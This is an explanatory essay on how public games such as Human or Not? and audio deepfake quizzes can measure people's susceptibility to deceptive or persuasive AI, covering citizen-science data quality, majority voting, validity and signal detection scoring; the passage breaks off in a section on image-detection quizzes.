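# Using public participation games to evaluate deceptive or persuasive AI outputs

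## What is a public participation game, and what could it measure about AI?

A public participation game is a game, online or in a public place, that anyone can play and that researchers use to collect data. In those about artificial intelligence, players try to pick out a synthetic voice, work out whether a chat partner is a person or a program, catch an AI system in a lie, or argue with one. The makers often present the scores as measures of how easily AI deceives or persuades people. Whether the scores measure this depends on what researchers record in each round.

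Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023), in *Human or Not?*, describe one such game, which their company, AI21 Labs of Israel, put online that year. Each player chatted with a stranger for two minutes. They took turns writing messages of at most 100 characters, with 20 seconds to write each one, and usually sent four or five each. The player then guessed whether the stranger was a person or a bot. More than 1.5 million people played in the first month, and they guessed right in 68% of games.

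That 68% is a share of games, not of people, so someone who played fifty times counts fifty times. It also combines two different results. Players were right 60% of the time when the partner was a bot and 73% of the time when it was a person, which implies that roughly four partners in ten were bots. This share is called the base rate, meaning the proportion of items or partners, in a game or in life, that really are fake, artificial or lying. With the same accuracy on each kind of partner, players would have scored about 61% overall if nine in ten partners had been bots, and about 72% if one in ten had been.

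Jannai and colleagues present the game as a measure of both how well chatbots mimic people and how well people recognise chatbots, but even the 60% combines the two, so it cannot distinguish a good bot from a poor judge. Their bots had invented life stories, deliberate spelling mistakes and a typing delay. Some of the humans pretended to be bots for fun, which probably lowered the 73%.

### Players as instruments, players as subjects

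Citizen science is research in which unpaid members of the public supply or process data. Coutrot and Spiers (2025), in *Citizen Science*, cite an early example, the Christmas Bird Count, which the Audubon Society began in 1900, and a later one, Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers have sorted pictures of galaxies since 2007. In a game with a purpose, people play for entertainment, and their ordinary play produces useful data. In the ESP Game, from 2003, two strangers see the same picture and score when both type the same word. Each matching word becomes a label for the picture, and by July 2008 about 200,000 players had supplied more than 50 million labels.

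These projects use bird counters and labellers as instruments to study the birds or the pictures, and don't study the volunteers themselves. If a volunteer mistakes a spiral galaxy for an elliptical one, the project can override the error with the majority answer from other volunteers.

A human-or-bot game measures how often players are fooled, so their mistakes are the data. Keeping only the majority answer would discard the mistakes of outvoted players, and dropping the weakest players would make the public look harder to fool than it is. Who takes part also matters far more than it does when volunteers classify galaxies, because the share of people a bot fools depends on who is playing, whereas a galaxy's shape is the same for every observer.

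Cognitive scientists have for some time run citizen science projects that study the participants' own behaviour. *From Players to Participants*, by Salouhou, Dubourg and colleagues, treats this as the distinctive feature of citizen science in the field. Its main example is Sea Hero Quest, a phone game that recorded how more than 4 million people found their way as they steered a boat between checkpoints. Public AI games are closer to Sea Hero Quest than to Galaxy Zoo because they also study how their players behave.

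People who run citizen science projects disagree about whether studies that collect data on their participants count as citizen science. *Contours of citizen science* (Haklay, Fraisl et al., 2021) cites one proposal that would exclude "data collection on participants". In its survey, 333 respondents, most of them practitioners, rated short case descriptions from 0 (not citizen science) to 100. For a case modelled on Galaxy Zoo, 46% of the ratings were 100 and 2% were 0. For a medical trial in which a patient reports symptoms through an app, written as a clear non-example, 17% were 100 and 21% were 0. So even specialists disagree about when a helper becomes a research subject, and a game's makers can easily use Galaxy Zoo's reputation to lend credibility to a different kind of data.

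### Four outcomes

Deception here means that an AI system's output produces a false belief in someone, whether or not the system has anything like an intention. A cloned voice deceives a listener who takes it for real, even if the listener forgets the message within a minute. Persuasion means changing what someone believes, intends or does, by true or false means, so a chatbot that uses accurate figures to talk a person into getting vaccinated persuades without deceiving.

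Susceptibility is how likely a given AI output is to deceive a person, or how much it persuades them, in a given setting. A person's susceptibility therefore varies with the output and the setting.

Suppose a cloned recording circulates in which a candidate for mayor announces the closure of the local hospital. This could lead to four outcomes: a listener may detect the fake, believe the falsehood that the candidate plans to close the hospital, change their opinion of the candidate, or act on it by changing their vote. One outcome doesn't necessarily guarantee or rule out another. A listener who detects the fake may still suspect that the plan exists, and one who takes the voice for real may not care because they settled on another candidate months ago.

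Action is the outcome least closely tied to detection. An employee who half suspects that the director's voice on the phone is cloned may still send the money, because refusing a director feels risky. An employee who is fully convinced by the clone sends nothing if the firm requires a return call to a known number before every transfer. In both cases, the employee's detection score would poorly predict the firm's loss.

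### Four kinds of game

In a spot-the-fake game, the player sees or hears an item and labels it real or fake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes an audio version. The player hears a voice clip, which they can replay at will, judges it, and immediately sees the correct answer and a machine detector's verdict. The score measures only detection. A player can go wrong by accepting a fake or by rejecting a real voice, so proper scoring separates sensitivity (how well the player tells fake from real) from response bias (a tendency to favour one answer regardless of the clip).

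In human-or-machine games, the player judges a conversation partner instead of an item. In one format, the player chats for two minutes and then only guesses whether the partner is a human or a machine. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes a version in which the chat lasts up to five minutes and the questioner also gives a confidence from 0 to 100 and, optionally, a reason. In *The Turing Game*, Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues (2025) put two people and one chatbot into the same game, where the people try to find each other while the chatbot tries to pass as one of them. All these games record what the player believes the partner is, but not whether the player would believe what the partner says. Those are different measures, because a person may well trust a chatbot on a factual matter while knowing that it is a chatbot.

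In a catch-the-liar game, the player judges whether a partner's statements are true, and may know from the start that the partner is a machine. Party games with hidden roles, such as Mafia, suit this purpose because the AI system plays a culprit and denies being one. A player who reaches the wrong verdict has believed a falsehood about a fact that the rules fixed in advance.

Change-my-mind games often have no right answer, so they can't be scored by percentage correct. The player marks an opinion on a scale before and after talking with an AI system, and the score is the distance between the two marks. To measure action as well, the designer of any of these games has to give players something real to do, such as donating part of a prize, and count how many do it.

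### What it takes to get from a score to a claim

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including for whom and compared with what. "The share of cloned voices that adults in Britain would take for real on a first hearing, unwarned" is an estimand, while "how good people are at spotting voice clones" is too vague to be one. A public game can't measure that share without further work. In Müller and Choong's game, for example, half of the clips are real, players can replay them, and the software picks harder fakes more often. It gives each voice system a weight of almost exactly 1 − *a*, where *a* is the accuracy with which players catch that system's fakes. A system that players catch 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.1 and one that they catch 60% of the time gets 0.4, so the harder system turns up four times as often. This is sensible for learning about difficult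 systems, but it means the average score on fakes describes a mix of systems that nobody meets outside the game.

Testing claims about causes requires two more tools, random assignment and a control group. In a change-my-mind game about a sugar tax, random assignment means that chance, not the player, decides who discusses the tax with the chatbot and who chats with it about gardening. The players who chat about gardening are the control group, and they show what would have happened without the tax discussion. Some of them will mark a different opinion the second time they are asked, merely because they have thought about the question again. Without a control group, the game would count that change as persuasion.

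Validity is the general word for whether a result supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. Three kinds matter here:

- Construct validity is whether a score measures the thing it is named after. A human-or-bot score with the label "susceptibility to deception" may largely measure how familiar players are with chatbots' writing habits.
- Internal validity is whether the treatment caused the difference between groups. If the players whom the sugar-tax chatbot annoys close the window, those who stay will look persuaded even though the argument moved nobody. Such early leaving is attrition, and it biases a result when leavers differ from stayers.
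- External validity is whether a result holds for other people, settings and materials. A player on the lookout for fakes may catch a cloned voice that would have fooled the same person during a busy afternoon at work.

A larger sample does not solve any of these problems. Ten million guesses are enough to estimate the 68% success rate in *Human or Not?* to within a small fraction of a percentage point. Jannai and colleagues fairly call this score statistically robust, but that robustness applies only to the success rate in that game.

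### Why use a public game at all?

Laboratory studies face the same questions, and so do studies on a paid panel, a pool of people whom a survey company or platform recruits and pays to take part. A public game mainly adds many more participants. Salouhou and colleagues calculated that testing the 4 million players of Sea Hero Quest in a laboratory for 15 minutes each would have taken a doctoral student 500 years of full-time work and cost around €25 million in salaries, plus €40 million to pay the participants €10 each. One of them co-founded the studio that made the game, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Large numbers matter for AI because there are so many systems to compare. Müller and Choong collected 35,532 judgements, but excluding those of real clips leaves an average of only about 130 for each of the 138 voice systems.

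The saving comes from lower variable costs. *Bit by Bit*, a book on digital social research, distinguishes these costs, which grow with each participant, from fixed costs, which stay the same however many people take part. It recommends automating experiments and making them enjoyable to bring variable costs to zero. The researchers behind TestMyBrain.org, where volunteers take psychological tests to learn about themselves, report in *Face recognition* that each additional participant costs them almost nothing.

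Salouhou and colleagues estimate the fixed cost of a custom-built research game at €50,000 to €300,000, which would pay 5,000 to 30,000 panel members at €10 each. A game saves money only if it draws more players than that. Of the ten projects they tabulate, four passed half a million participants, but another four drew about 10,000 or fewer. A chatbot game also has some variable cost, because its operators pay for every message the model writes.

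There is good evidence that volunteers take tasks seriously and that well-known effects show up among them. Brown, Zeidman and colleagues (2014), in *Crowdsourcing for Cognitive Science*, reproduced standard laboratory results with phone games that 16,233 people played within a month. *Volunteer Science* reports six studies of classic behaviours from social psychology on an online volunteer platform. Strange, Enos and colleagues (2019), in *Online volunteer laboratories for human subjects research*, found that volunteers' answers were comparable in quality to those of paid respondents, though their motives differed. These studies are weaker evidence of how common an effect is. An effect that nearly everybody shows will appear in almost any crowd, but a figure such as "60% of people" can be right for one crowd and wrong for the next. Volunteers choose to take part (self-selection), and Coutrot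 and Spiers warn that people keen on games or science are over-represented. One remedy is a bridging sample, a smaller, properly sampled group that plays the same game and is used to check and correct the volunteers' results.

Public games can also reach people in many countries more cheaply than laboratory studies can. Salouhou and colleagues report that the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare, gathered 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. The AI games have made little use of this reach so far. *Human or Not?* accepted only Latin letters and emojis to keep the chats in English, and Müller and Choong's clips are all in English.

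Players can also choose to keep playing. Panel members stop when the paid task ends, while players of *Human or Not?* could return as often as they liked, and 136 of Müller and Choong's 1,768 players were still judging clips at round 50. With many judgements from one person, a researcher can estimate that person's skill instead of only the crowd's average. But earlier play or feedback also changes how people perform, which is called a learning effect, so a player's fiftieth answer is not the same kind of evidence as their first.

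The advantage most specific to AI is that a game that stays online can test a new model soon after its release. The bots in *Human or Not?* ran on models from early 2023, including GPT-4, so the 60% figure applies only to those models. Jannai and colleagues intended their game to be reused with newer models, and Müller and Choong have done this with a 2021 study, keeping its interface and sampling rule but replacing its 13 voice systems with 138. Accuracy on fake clips changed little between the two rounds, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong attribute the drop on real clips to growing distrust of genuine speech. They may be right, but the players were different people, and at least some of the real recordings came from collections that did not exist in 2021, so harder clips could explain part of the drop. Including a fixed set of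 old clips, real and fake, in every round would help separate the two explanations.

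## What makes volunteers' data trustworthy in citizen science, and does it carry over?

Volunteers who sort galaxies or wildlife photographs make many mistakes, yet citizen science projects have found ways to get accurate data from their answers. Makers of public AI games can use some of these methods, but not the best known one, which is taking the majority answer.

### Accurate data from inaccurate volunteers

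Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing data quality in citizen science*, reviewed how ecological and environmental projects deal with error. Volunteers typically identify species correctly 70% to 95% of the time. Professionals make mistakes too. In Alaska, experienced observers in aircraft recorded only 68% of the moose known to be there, even under ideal conditions. Kosmala and colleagues therefore want reviewers to judge each dataset by its methods rather than by whether volunteers or professionals collected it.

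The most obvious way to make volunteers' data trustworthy is to train the volunteers. Those on the Monarch Larva Monitoring Project attend workshops of 4 to 11 hours, and their data are at least about as good as those of hired field assistants. Volunteers can also be trained as they work. On Stardust@home, a site where volunteers look for specks of interstellar dust in microscope images, the researchers mix in images whose answers they already know and tell volunteers how well they did on them. The results show the researchers how far to trust each volunteer and give the volunteers a chance to improve.

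A project can also show each item to many people and combine their answers. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) describes how this worked in Snapshot Serengeti, a website where more than 28,000 untrained volunteers identified animals in photographs from automatic cameras in Tanzania. About 27 people saw each image, and the project used the most common answer. If seven people out of fifteen chose wildebeest, five chose buffalo and three chose topi (an antelope), the image was labelled wildebeest.

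To test the method, experts checked 3,829 randomly chosen images, and the volunteers' combined answer matched theirs on 97.9%. A single volunteer was right about 85% of the time and a single expert 96.6%, so the combined answer was slightly more accurate than one expert, since experts also make mistakes when they get tired or click the wrong button. Five volunteers were enough for 90% accuracy and ten for 95%, and adding more than twenty made little difference.

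For a few very rare animals, such as civets and striped hyenas, the combined answer stayed unreliable even with thirty volunteers. People are especially eager to report rare species, so they tend to make the same errors, which don't cancel out. Accuracy also varies by project. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* reports 93.5% accuracy for AmazonCam Tambopata, a camera project that combined answers in the same way.

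When errors tend in one direction, a project has to estimate that bias and correct for it. Suppose expert checks show that volunteers report a hyena in 80% of the images that contain one and in 1% of the images that don't. If they report hyenas in 3% of all images, the true share *x* satisfies 0.80*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*) = 0.03, which gives about 2.5%. Real projects use more elaborate models that account for factors such as the observer's experience or the time of day, and these work only if the project recorded those details. Kosmala and colleagues know of only one bias unique to citizen science, which is that volunteers may vary widely in background, ability, effort and commitment.

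### The mirrored galaxies

Galaxy Zoo has the best example of a check built into a project's own task. Volunteers recorded which way each spiral galaxy winds. Among galaxies on which more than 80% of the votes agreed, 18,471 had arms that trace an S and 17,100 had arms that trace a Z. Cosmologists assume that the universe has no preferred direction, so the two numbers should have been nearly equal. The gap was far too wide for chance, so either the sky really had more S-shaped spirals or the volunteers were biased toward seeing them.

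Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, tested whether the surplus of S galaxies was real or came from volunteers' bias by showing volunteers 91,303 galaxies again as mirror images, along with unmirrored black-and-white copies. Mirroring turns every S into a Z, so a real surplus of S galaxies would have become a surplus of Z. But volunteers still favoured S, which received 5.9% of the votes on the mirrored images against 5.6% for Z, compared with 6.0% and 5.5% on the unmirrored copies. In an effectively random sample, the researchers then kept only galaxies that passed the 80% threshold both mirrored and unmirrored, and counted 739 of each type.

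They made the unmirrored copies because they could not fairly compare new votes with old ones. Volunteers' behaviour changed detectably from month to month, especially when a newsletter brought a surge of visitors.

Collecting more votes would not have exposed the problem. Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, found that the surplus shrank but did not disappear even among galaxies on which every volunteer agreed. Volunteers almost never mistook a Z for an S, but when a galaxy was so indistinct that many people saw no spiral, those who did see one were slightly more likely to report an S. The surplus vanished when Hayes and colleagues used software that had no information about winding direction to select the spirals. The cause may be human vision or the design of the web page, and neither team could tell which.

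### When the volunteers are playing a game

The ESP Game, in which two strangers label the same picture, has no experts or known answers to check the labels against. It relies on the partners being unable to communicate. They share only the picture, so the best way to match is to type what it shows. But players score for matching rather than for describing the picture well, and obvious words match fastest. "Dog" is more likely to match than "terrier", and "sky" fits many outdoor photographs. Without some correction, many pairs would supply the same few labels.

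The correction is a list of "taboo words". Once enough pairs have agreed on a word for a picture, the game displays it as off limits, and later pairs must find another. This makes the labels more varied, but it does not guarantee that players look harder, because they can guess new labels from the taboo words. If "beach" and "sand" are taboo, for example, "sea" is an easy guess. *Rethinking the ESP Game* (Weber, Robertson and Vojnović, 2008) describes a program that guessed likely labels from the words already attached to a picture, without analysing the picture itself. It matched its human partner on 69% of all pictures, and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word.

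Agreement between strangers shows that they expect the same answer, which is weaker evidence that the answer is correct than it seems. An AI game that rewarded players for agreeing with each other would reward shared hunches, such as the idea that bots never misspell a word. That hunch would have misled players of *Human or Not?*, where bots made spelling mistakes on purpose.

People who play for fun might also neglect the scientific task. In *Gamers, Citizen Scientists, and Data*, Prestopnik, Crowston and Wang report on two games they built, in which players describe the features of moths in photographs so that biologists can identify the species. Happy Match is little more than the sorting task with a score. Forgotten Island is a science-fiction adventure in which players sort moths to earn in-game money. Accuracy was 79.2% among 1,500 players of Happy Match and 77.5% among 842 players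 of Forgotten Island. Both figures are somewhat too high because the researchers accepted any answer that was possible for the species. *Exploring Data Quality in Games With a Purpose*, an earlier paper by the same team, reported 80.6% and 80.2% with fewer players (289 and 81).

The small gap came largely from Forgotten Island players who had stopped trying. They answered very quickly, did no better than chance and habitually picked the first of the seven options. After the researchers dropped everyone whose accuracy was below 60%, the figures were 79.9% for Happy Match and 80.5% for Forgotten Island, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Players chose which game to play, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a game's design from that of the people it attracted. This hardly matters for sorting moths, but it matters a lot for studying how players think.

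### Why a majority vote hides the people who were fooled

If each player who hears a cloned voice recognises it as fake 60% of the time, and players make mistakes independently, a majority vote of three players is right 64.8% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. With 25 players the vote is right 85% of the time, and with 101 players 98%.

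The 98% measures how far a researcher can trust the label that 101 players collectively give a clip. That label would be valuable if nobody knew which clips were fake, but the game's makers already know. The 60% measures the accuracy of one person hearing one clip alone, which is how people encounter cloned voices outside the game, for example in a phone call from someone posing as a relative in trouble. The clone fools 40 in every 100 listeners, but the combined label doesn't show their mistakes.

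A vote doesn't always flatter the players, either. Suppose instead that half of the clones are crude and 90% of players catch them, while the other half are so good that only 30% do. An average player is still right 60% of the time, but adding voters now makes the result worse:

| Players voting | Vote is right if 60% catch every clone | Vote is right if 90% catch half of the clones and 30% catch the rest |
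|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 58% |
| 25 | 85% | 51% |
| 101 | 98% | 50% |

Voting amplifies whatever most people already think about an item. With enough voters, the majority will therefore catch every crude clone but miss every clone that fools most people. For the same reason, thirty volunteers together still misidentified striped hyenas.

Several other quality controls fail for the same reason. Kosmala and colleagues report that accuracy in Snapshot Serengeti rose from 96.4% to 98.6% when researchers gave more weight to volunteers who usually agreed with the rest. In an AI game, this weighting would discount the players whom the AI fools most easily. If players were trained before they started, the game would measure how susceptible trained people are. The 60% cut-off that Prestopnik and colleagues used removed about 9% of Forgotten Island players, but it might remove half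 the players in a human-or-bot game, where average accuracy on bots is around 60%.

Even the hyena calculation has a different purpose in a spot-the-fake game. It uses the 80% and the 1% only to correct a count of hyenas. The game's corresponding numbers, the share of fakes that players catch and the share of real clips that they wrongly reject, are themselves the result.

Showing one item to many people is still worthwhile if researchers keep the individual answers. Swanson and colleagues scored how evenly the votes on each image were spread across species, from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1. When the score was below 0.5, the combined answer was right 99.8% of the time, so experts could concentrate on the images that divided people. In an AI game, the split in votes is itself worth reporting, because a clone that fools 45% of players is much more dangerous than one that fools 5%, though both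 would count as caught under a majority vote.

### Which checks carry over

Known-answer items carry over with one change. Every clip in a spot-the-fake game already has a known answer, so an error may mean that the clip fooled the player or that the player wasn't listening. To tell these apart, a designer can add a few clips that any attentive listener would get right, such as the flat, robotic speech of old text-to-speech software. Researchers can then exclude players who miss several of these, without looking at how they did on the hard clips. They can also exclude players who answer almost instantly and always press the same button. That pattern is evidence of not trying, whereas a low score alone is not. Neither rule will catch people who spoil the data with care, such as those who posed as bots in *Human or Not?*

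The mirror test carries over well. A designer can pair each cloned clip with a genuine recording of the same speaker reading the same sentence through the same microphone. If players reject the genuine recording as often as the clone, they are reacting to the accent or the background hiss rather than the cloning. In a change-my-mind game, the designer can add a chatbot that argues the opposite side. If opinions shift in favour of a sugar tax whichever side the chatbot takes, its arguments are not the cause. Swapping the "real" and "fake" buttons for half of the players would control for button position, one of the suspected causes in the galaxy case. Both versions should run at the same time, since a news story about deepfakes could change players' behaviour at least as much as a newsletter did.

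Comparison with laboratory results can show whether unsupervised volunteers make an effort. In *Is the Web as good as the lab?*, Germine, Nakayama and colleagues (2012) compared visitors to TestMyBrain.org with conventional samples on five tests of perception and memory. On a face memory test, 4,080 web volunteers scored higher than one published laboratory sample, about the same as another and lower than a third. Reliability, which measures from 0 to 1 how consistently a test's questions rank the people who take it, was 0.90 online and 0.86 to 0.88 in the laboratories. Careless clicking would have lowered the online figure.

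There was also little sign of cheating. Web volunteers could have written down the word pairs and strings of digits they were asked to remember, yet they did worse on both tasks than women of the same age at Wellesley, a selective American college whose students were likely to do well without cheating.

These results come from fairly diligent volunteers, because Germine and colleagues counted only those who finished every test in a set and then excluded 7% to 13% of them for reasons such as technical trouble or admitted cheating. The results also support the claim that volunteers' data are not unusually noisy more strongly than the claim that their average is right. The web volunteers could not have matched all three laboratory averages for face memory, because those averages differed from one another. This limitation matters for an AI game that reports "40% of people fooled", because that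 figure is an average.

*A New Remote Guided Method for Supervised Web-Based Cognitive Testing* points out that most online studies don't record what equipment participants use or where they are. This could change results for cloned voices, because a phone's loudspeaker may hide flaws that headphones would reveal.

A game may not measure what its makers say it does, even when people play it carefully. To check, researchers have to give the same people both the game and an established test. Pedersen, Castaño Díaz and colleagues did this in *Measuring Cognitive Abilities in the Wild* (2020) with Skill Lab, a set of six small games that they launched in Denmark in 2018 with the country's public broadcaster. On mobile devices, 6,369 people played at least one game. The app also contained 14 standard psychological tasks, which were optional and rather tedious, and 1,351 players completed enough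 of them for the researchers to score at least one ability. The team built models that predicted the task scores from behaviour in the games, such as reaction times and errors.

The team accepted a model if its predictions correlated above 0.2 with the task scores of players whose data had not been used to build it. Models for ten of the 13 abilities passed, although a later analysis kept only eight. The correlations ran from 0.24 for planning (117 players) to 0.55 for choice reaction time, the speed of picking the right response out of several (58 players). The largest group, 840 players, had a correlation of 0.52 for telling visual categories apart. A correlation of 0.55 means that the game accounts for about 30% of the differences between people on the task, and 0.24 means about 6%. The reaction-time model's correlation was much higher, at 0.80, when it was tested on the same 58 players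 who supplied the data to build it.

Reading comprehension was one of the three failures. The designers had built one of the games, Robot Reboot, to test it, but the correlation was −0.02, effectively zero.

Skill Lab's results are fairly typical. Bipp, Wee and colleagues (2024), in *The Relationship Between Game-Related Assessment and Traditional Measures of Cognitive Ability*, combined 52 samples totaling more than 6,100 adults and found an average correlation of 0.30 between game scores and traditional tests, or 0.45 after statistical correction. Games intended to test cognitive ability correlated no more strongly with the traditional tests than other games did.

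An AI game would be harder to validate than Skill Lab because there are no equally established tests of susceptibility to deceptive or persuasive AI. Its makers would have to create such tests, perhaps by playing cloned voices to people who have no particular reason to expect them. Until they do, a "deception score" is about as unproven as Robot Reboot was as a reading test before anyone checked it.

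### Players who ask an AI, and players who are one

In 2012, cheating on an online test mostly meant writing things down. Today a player can run a suspicious clip through a detector, or paste a conversation into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. The score then reflects the player and the software together, rather than the player's own susceptibility. This may still be worth studying, since people could do the same outside the game. An AI agent can also play the whole game by itself.

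Most of the evidence on whether participants use language models to do their tasks comes from paid work. In a small study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) hired people on Amazon's crowd-work platform to summarise texts. The researchers estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on their keystrokes and the wording of their summaries. In a follow-up with other colleagues, they cut this use by about half by asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste.

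Automated respondents are harder to stop. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that answers surveys in character as a specific made-up person. In 6,000 trials it passed 99.8% of attention checks, which researchers insert to catch careless or automated respondents. It also imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and made plausible typing mistakes. Models have improved since then. Easy known-answer clips will still catch bored people, but a game's makers shouldn't count on them to catch machines.

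Time limits help against players who consult software by hand. *Human or Not?* allows 20 seconds per message, which leaves little time to copy a chat into another window, though an automated player could easily keep up. Researchers could also check whether a player makes the same mistakes as a detector. Müller and Choong's game already shows a machine detector's verdict on every clip. If people and detectors misjudge different clips, a player who catches the fakes that fool most people but misses the ones that fool a popular detector is probably copying its answers. This method would need testing, and it would miss anyone who used a detector the researchers hadn't considered.

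People have less reason to automate their answers in an unpaid game than in a paid panel because there is no fee to earn, although a leaderboard may tempt a few. Automated players are a greater danger to the bridging sample, because researchers may well recruit it from a paid panel. Fifty of them would make no difference among the 1.5 million people who played *Human or Not?*, but they would make up a tenth of a bridging sample of 500 and distort the correction that researchers apply to everyone else. The safest course is to test at least part of that sample in person, where a researcher can see who is answering.

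## How well do players tell AI-made media from real media, and how should that be scored?

Average scores in public spot-the-fake tests range from 54% to 85%. Much of that difference is probably due to which fakes the test makers chose and how they showed them, rather than how perceptive the players were.

### One audio game, played in 2021 and 2026

Researchers at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, have twice run the audio game that Müller and Choong describe, using the same interface both times. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) reports the first round, in which 472 people made 14,912 judgements. The second round had almost four times as many players.

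Anyone can play on the website without registering and stop at any time. Players first give their age, rate their computing skills from 1 to 5 and say whether English is their native language. Half of the clips are real. After each clip, players see the correct answer and a machine detector's classification.

The 13 voice systems in the 2021 round came from a research collection for testing voice-fraud detectors, while the 138 in the 2026 round included commercial services such as ElevenLabs. Players' accuracy on fakes barely changed between rounds, but their accuracy on real clips fell by almost nine percentage points. In the 2026 round, players identified as fake 61.3% of clips from commercial services, 75.4% of those from an older family of speech models, and 85.9% of those from a newer research collection.

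The machine detector was right 94.5% of the time in 2026. A detector in the 2021 study scored about as well, but it had learned to use the length of the silence in a recording, which revealed many of the fakes. Once the researchers trimmed the silence, a detector did about as well as the players and had difficulty with the same systems.

### Separating skill from suspicion

The share of fakes that a player catches is a poor measure of skill, because a player who always answers "fake" catches all of them. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) gives an example. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 96.2% of AI-made portraits, compared with 84.7% for people, but it also called 68% of the real photographs AI-made, compared with 14% for people.

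Signal detection theory separates the two influences on such scores, sensitivity and response bias. It assumes that every clip gives the listener some impression of fakeness. Fakes give a stronger impression on average, but some real clips seem more fake than some fakes. The listener sets a threshold and answers "fake" to anything above it. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions given by fake and real clips, in standard deviations. Response bias (c) is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages.

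Both come from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of fakes that the player calls fake, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of real clips that the player calls fake:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the player is guessing. With no bias, a d′ of 1 gives 69% accuracy and a d′ of 2 gives 84%. If c is negative, the player leans towards answering "fake", and if it is positive, towards "real".

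Measuring discrimination (d′) separately from response bias (c) is useful when a study might have changed people's suspicion instead of their skill. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a training session that used 50 AI-made images and only 7 real ones, which could have taught the analysts to answer "AI" more often. After the training, d′ had risen by 0.36, while c had moved by −0.12, a change small enough to be chance.

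The formulas don't work for a player with a perfect record, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of items. A player who catches all ten of ten fakes then has a hit rate of 10.5/11, or 95%.

### Are listeners more suspicious, or worse at telling?

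By signal detection theory, people have become worse at telling fake speech from real, because they now mistake real speech for fake more often but catch fakes at the same rate. Müller and Choong conclude instead that people distrust real speech more but are no worse at hearing the signs of a fake, which the stable accuracy on fakes seems to support.

In 2021 the hit rate was 72.9% and the false-alarm rate 27.3%, so d′ = 0.61 − (−0.60) = 1.21, and c was almost exactly 0. In 2026 the rates were 71.2% and 35.9%, so d′ = 0.56 − (−0.36) = 0.92, and c was −0.10. Players leaned slightly more towards "fake" in 2026, but they were also worse at telling fakes from real clips.

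If players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes as well as rejecting more real clips. Had d′ stayed at 1.21, a false-alarm rate of 35.9% would mean a hit rate of about 80%, but players caught 71% of fakes. Of the 8.6 percentage points they lost on real clips, roughly five come from lower sensitivity and three and a half from the change in bias.

d′ depends on the clips as much as on the listeners, so a fall in d′ doesn't mean that people's hearing or judgement got worse. With the 2026 false-alarm rate applied to every type of voice, d′ is about 1.4 for the newer research collection and 0.65 for the commercial services. The same listeners would therefore get a lower d′ in a game with more commercial voices. The real clips also changed. They came from the same collection as the fakes in 2021 and from three others in 2026, so they may have become harder to recognise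 as real.

The researchers also excluded players with fewer than ten rounds in 2021, but only those with fewer than five in 2026. Players improve over about their first twenty rounds, so the later figures may include more beginners' answers.

Pooling everyone's answers can also lower d′ when players differ in how suspicious they are. If one very suspicious player (c = −1) and one very trusting player (c = +1) each have a d′ of 2, together they catch 74% of fakes and mistake 26% of real clips for fakes, which gives a pooled d′ of only 1.28. So if players differed more in how suspicious they were in 2026, the pooled d′ would fall even if nobody had become less sensitive. Müller and Choong have published every judgement from 2026 with an anonymous player number, so anyone could calculate d′ separately for each of the more active players.

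### How showing harder fakes lowers the score

The game's adaptive sampling, which plays harder voice systems more often, makes the players look worse than they would with an even mix.

In 2021 the weight for each system was 1 − *a*/1.03, where *a* is the share of its fakes that players had caught so far. Players caught more than 99% of the fakes from the easiest system and only 50% to 60% from the two hardest. If a game used just two systems, with accuracies of 99% and 55%, their weights would be 0.04 and 0.47, so the hard one would appear twelve times as often. Overall accuracy in the game would then be 58%, although the plain average of the two accuracies is 77%.

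More generally, if *m* is the plain average across systems and *v* is the variance of their accuracies, the game's reported accuracy is about *m* − *v*/(1.03 − *m*), so it falls further below the plain average as the systems differ more. If accuracy across the 138 systems had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the reported 71.2% would correspond to a plain average of about 77%. This gap also depends on which systems are in the game, so 72.9% and 71.2% aren't directly comparable, and their closeness may be partly a coincidence.

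Researchers can undo this by calculating accuracy for each system and averaging across systems, or by weighting each judgement by the inverse of its chance of selection. Weighting systems equally gives the accuracy for a typical system. To get the accuracy for a typical cloned voice in circulation, researchers would have to weight each system by how much people use it, and usage figures are hard to find. With either weighting, estimates for the easy systems will be rough because those systems have few judgements. With the minimum of ten judgements that Müller and Choong required, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of more than 9 percentage points.

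Reweighting can't undo any effect the sampling rule had on the players. Someone who keeps learning that convincing clips were fake may start to doubt real ones, so the rule could have caused some of the false alarms.

### Pictures and hotel reviews

Makers of image games also choose how hard to make them. Microsoft's Real or Not quiz shows 15 images chosen at random from about 350 real photographs and more than 700 AI-made ones, and its makers tried to include both easy and hard fakes. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements that 12,500 people made during one week in August 2024. Players were right 62% of the time, which Roca and colleagues call slightly better than flipping a coin.

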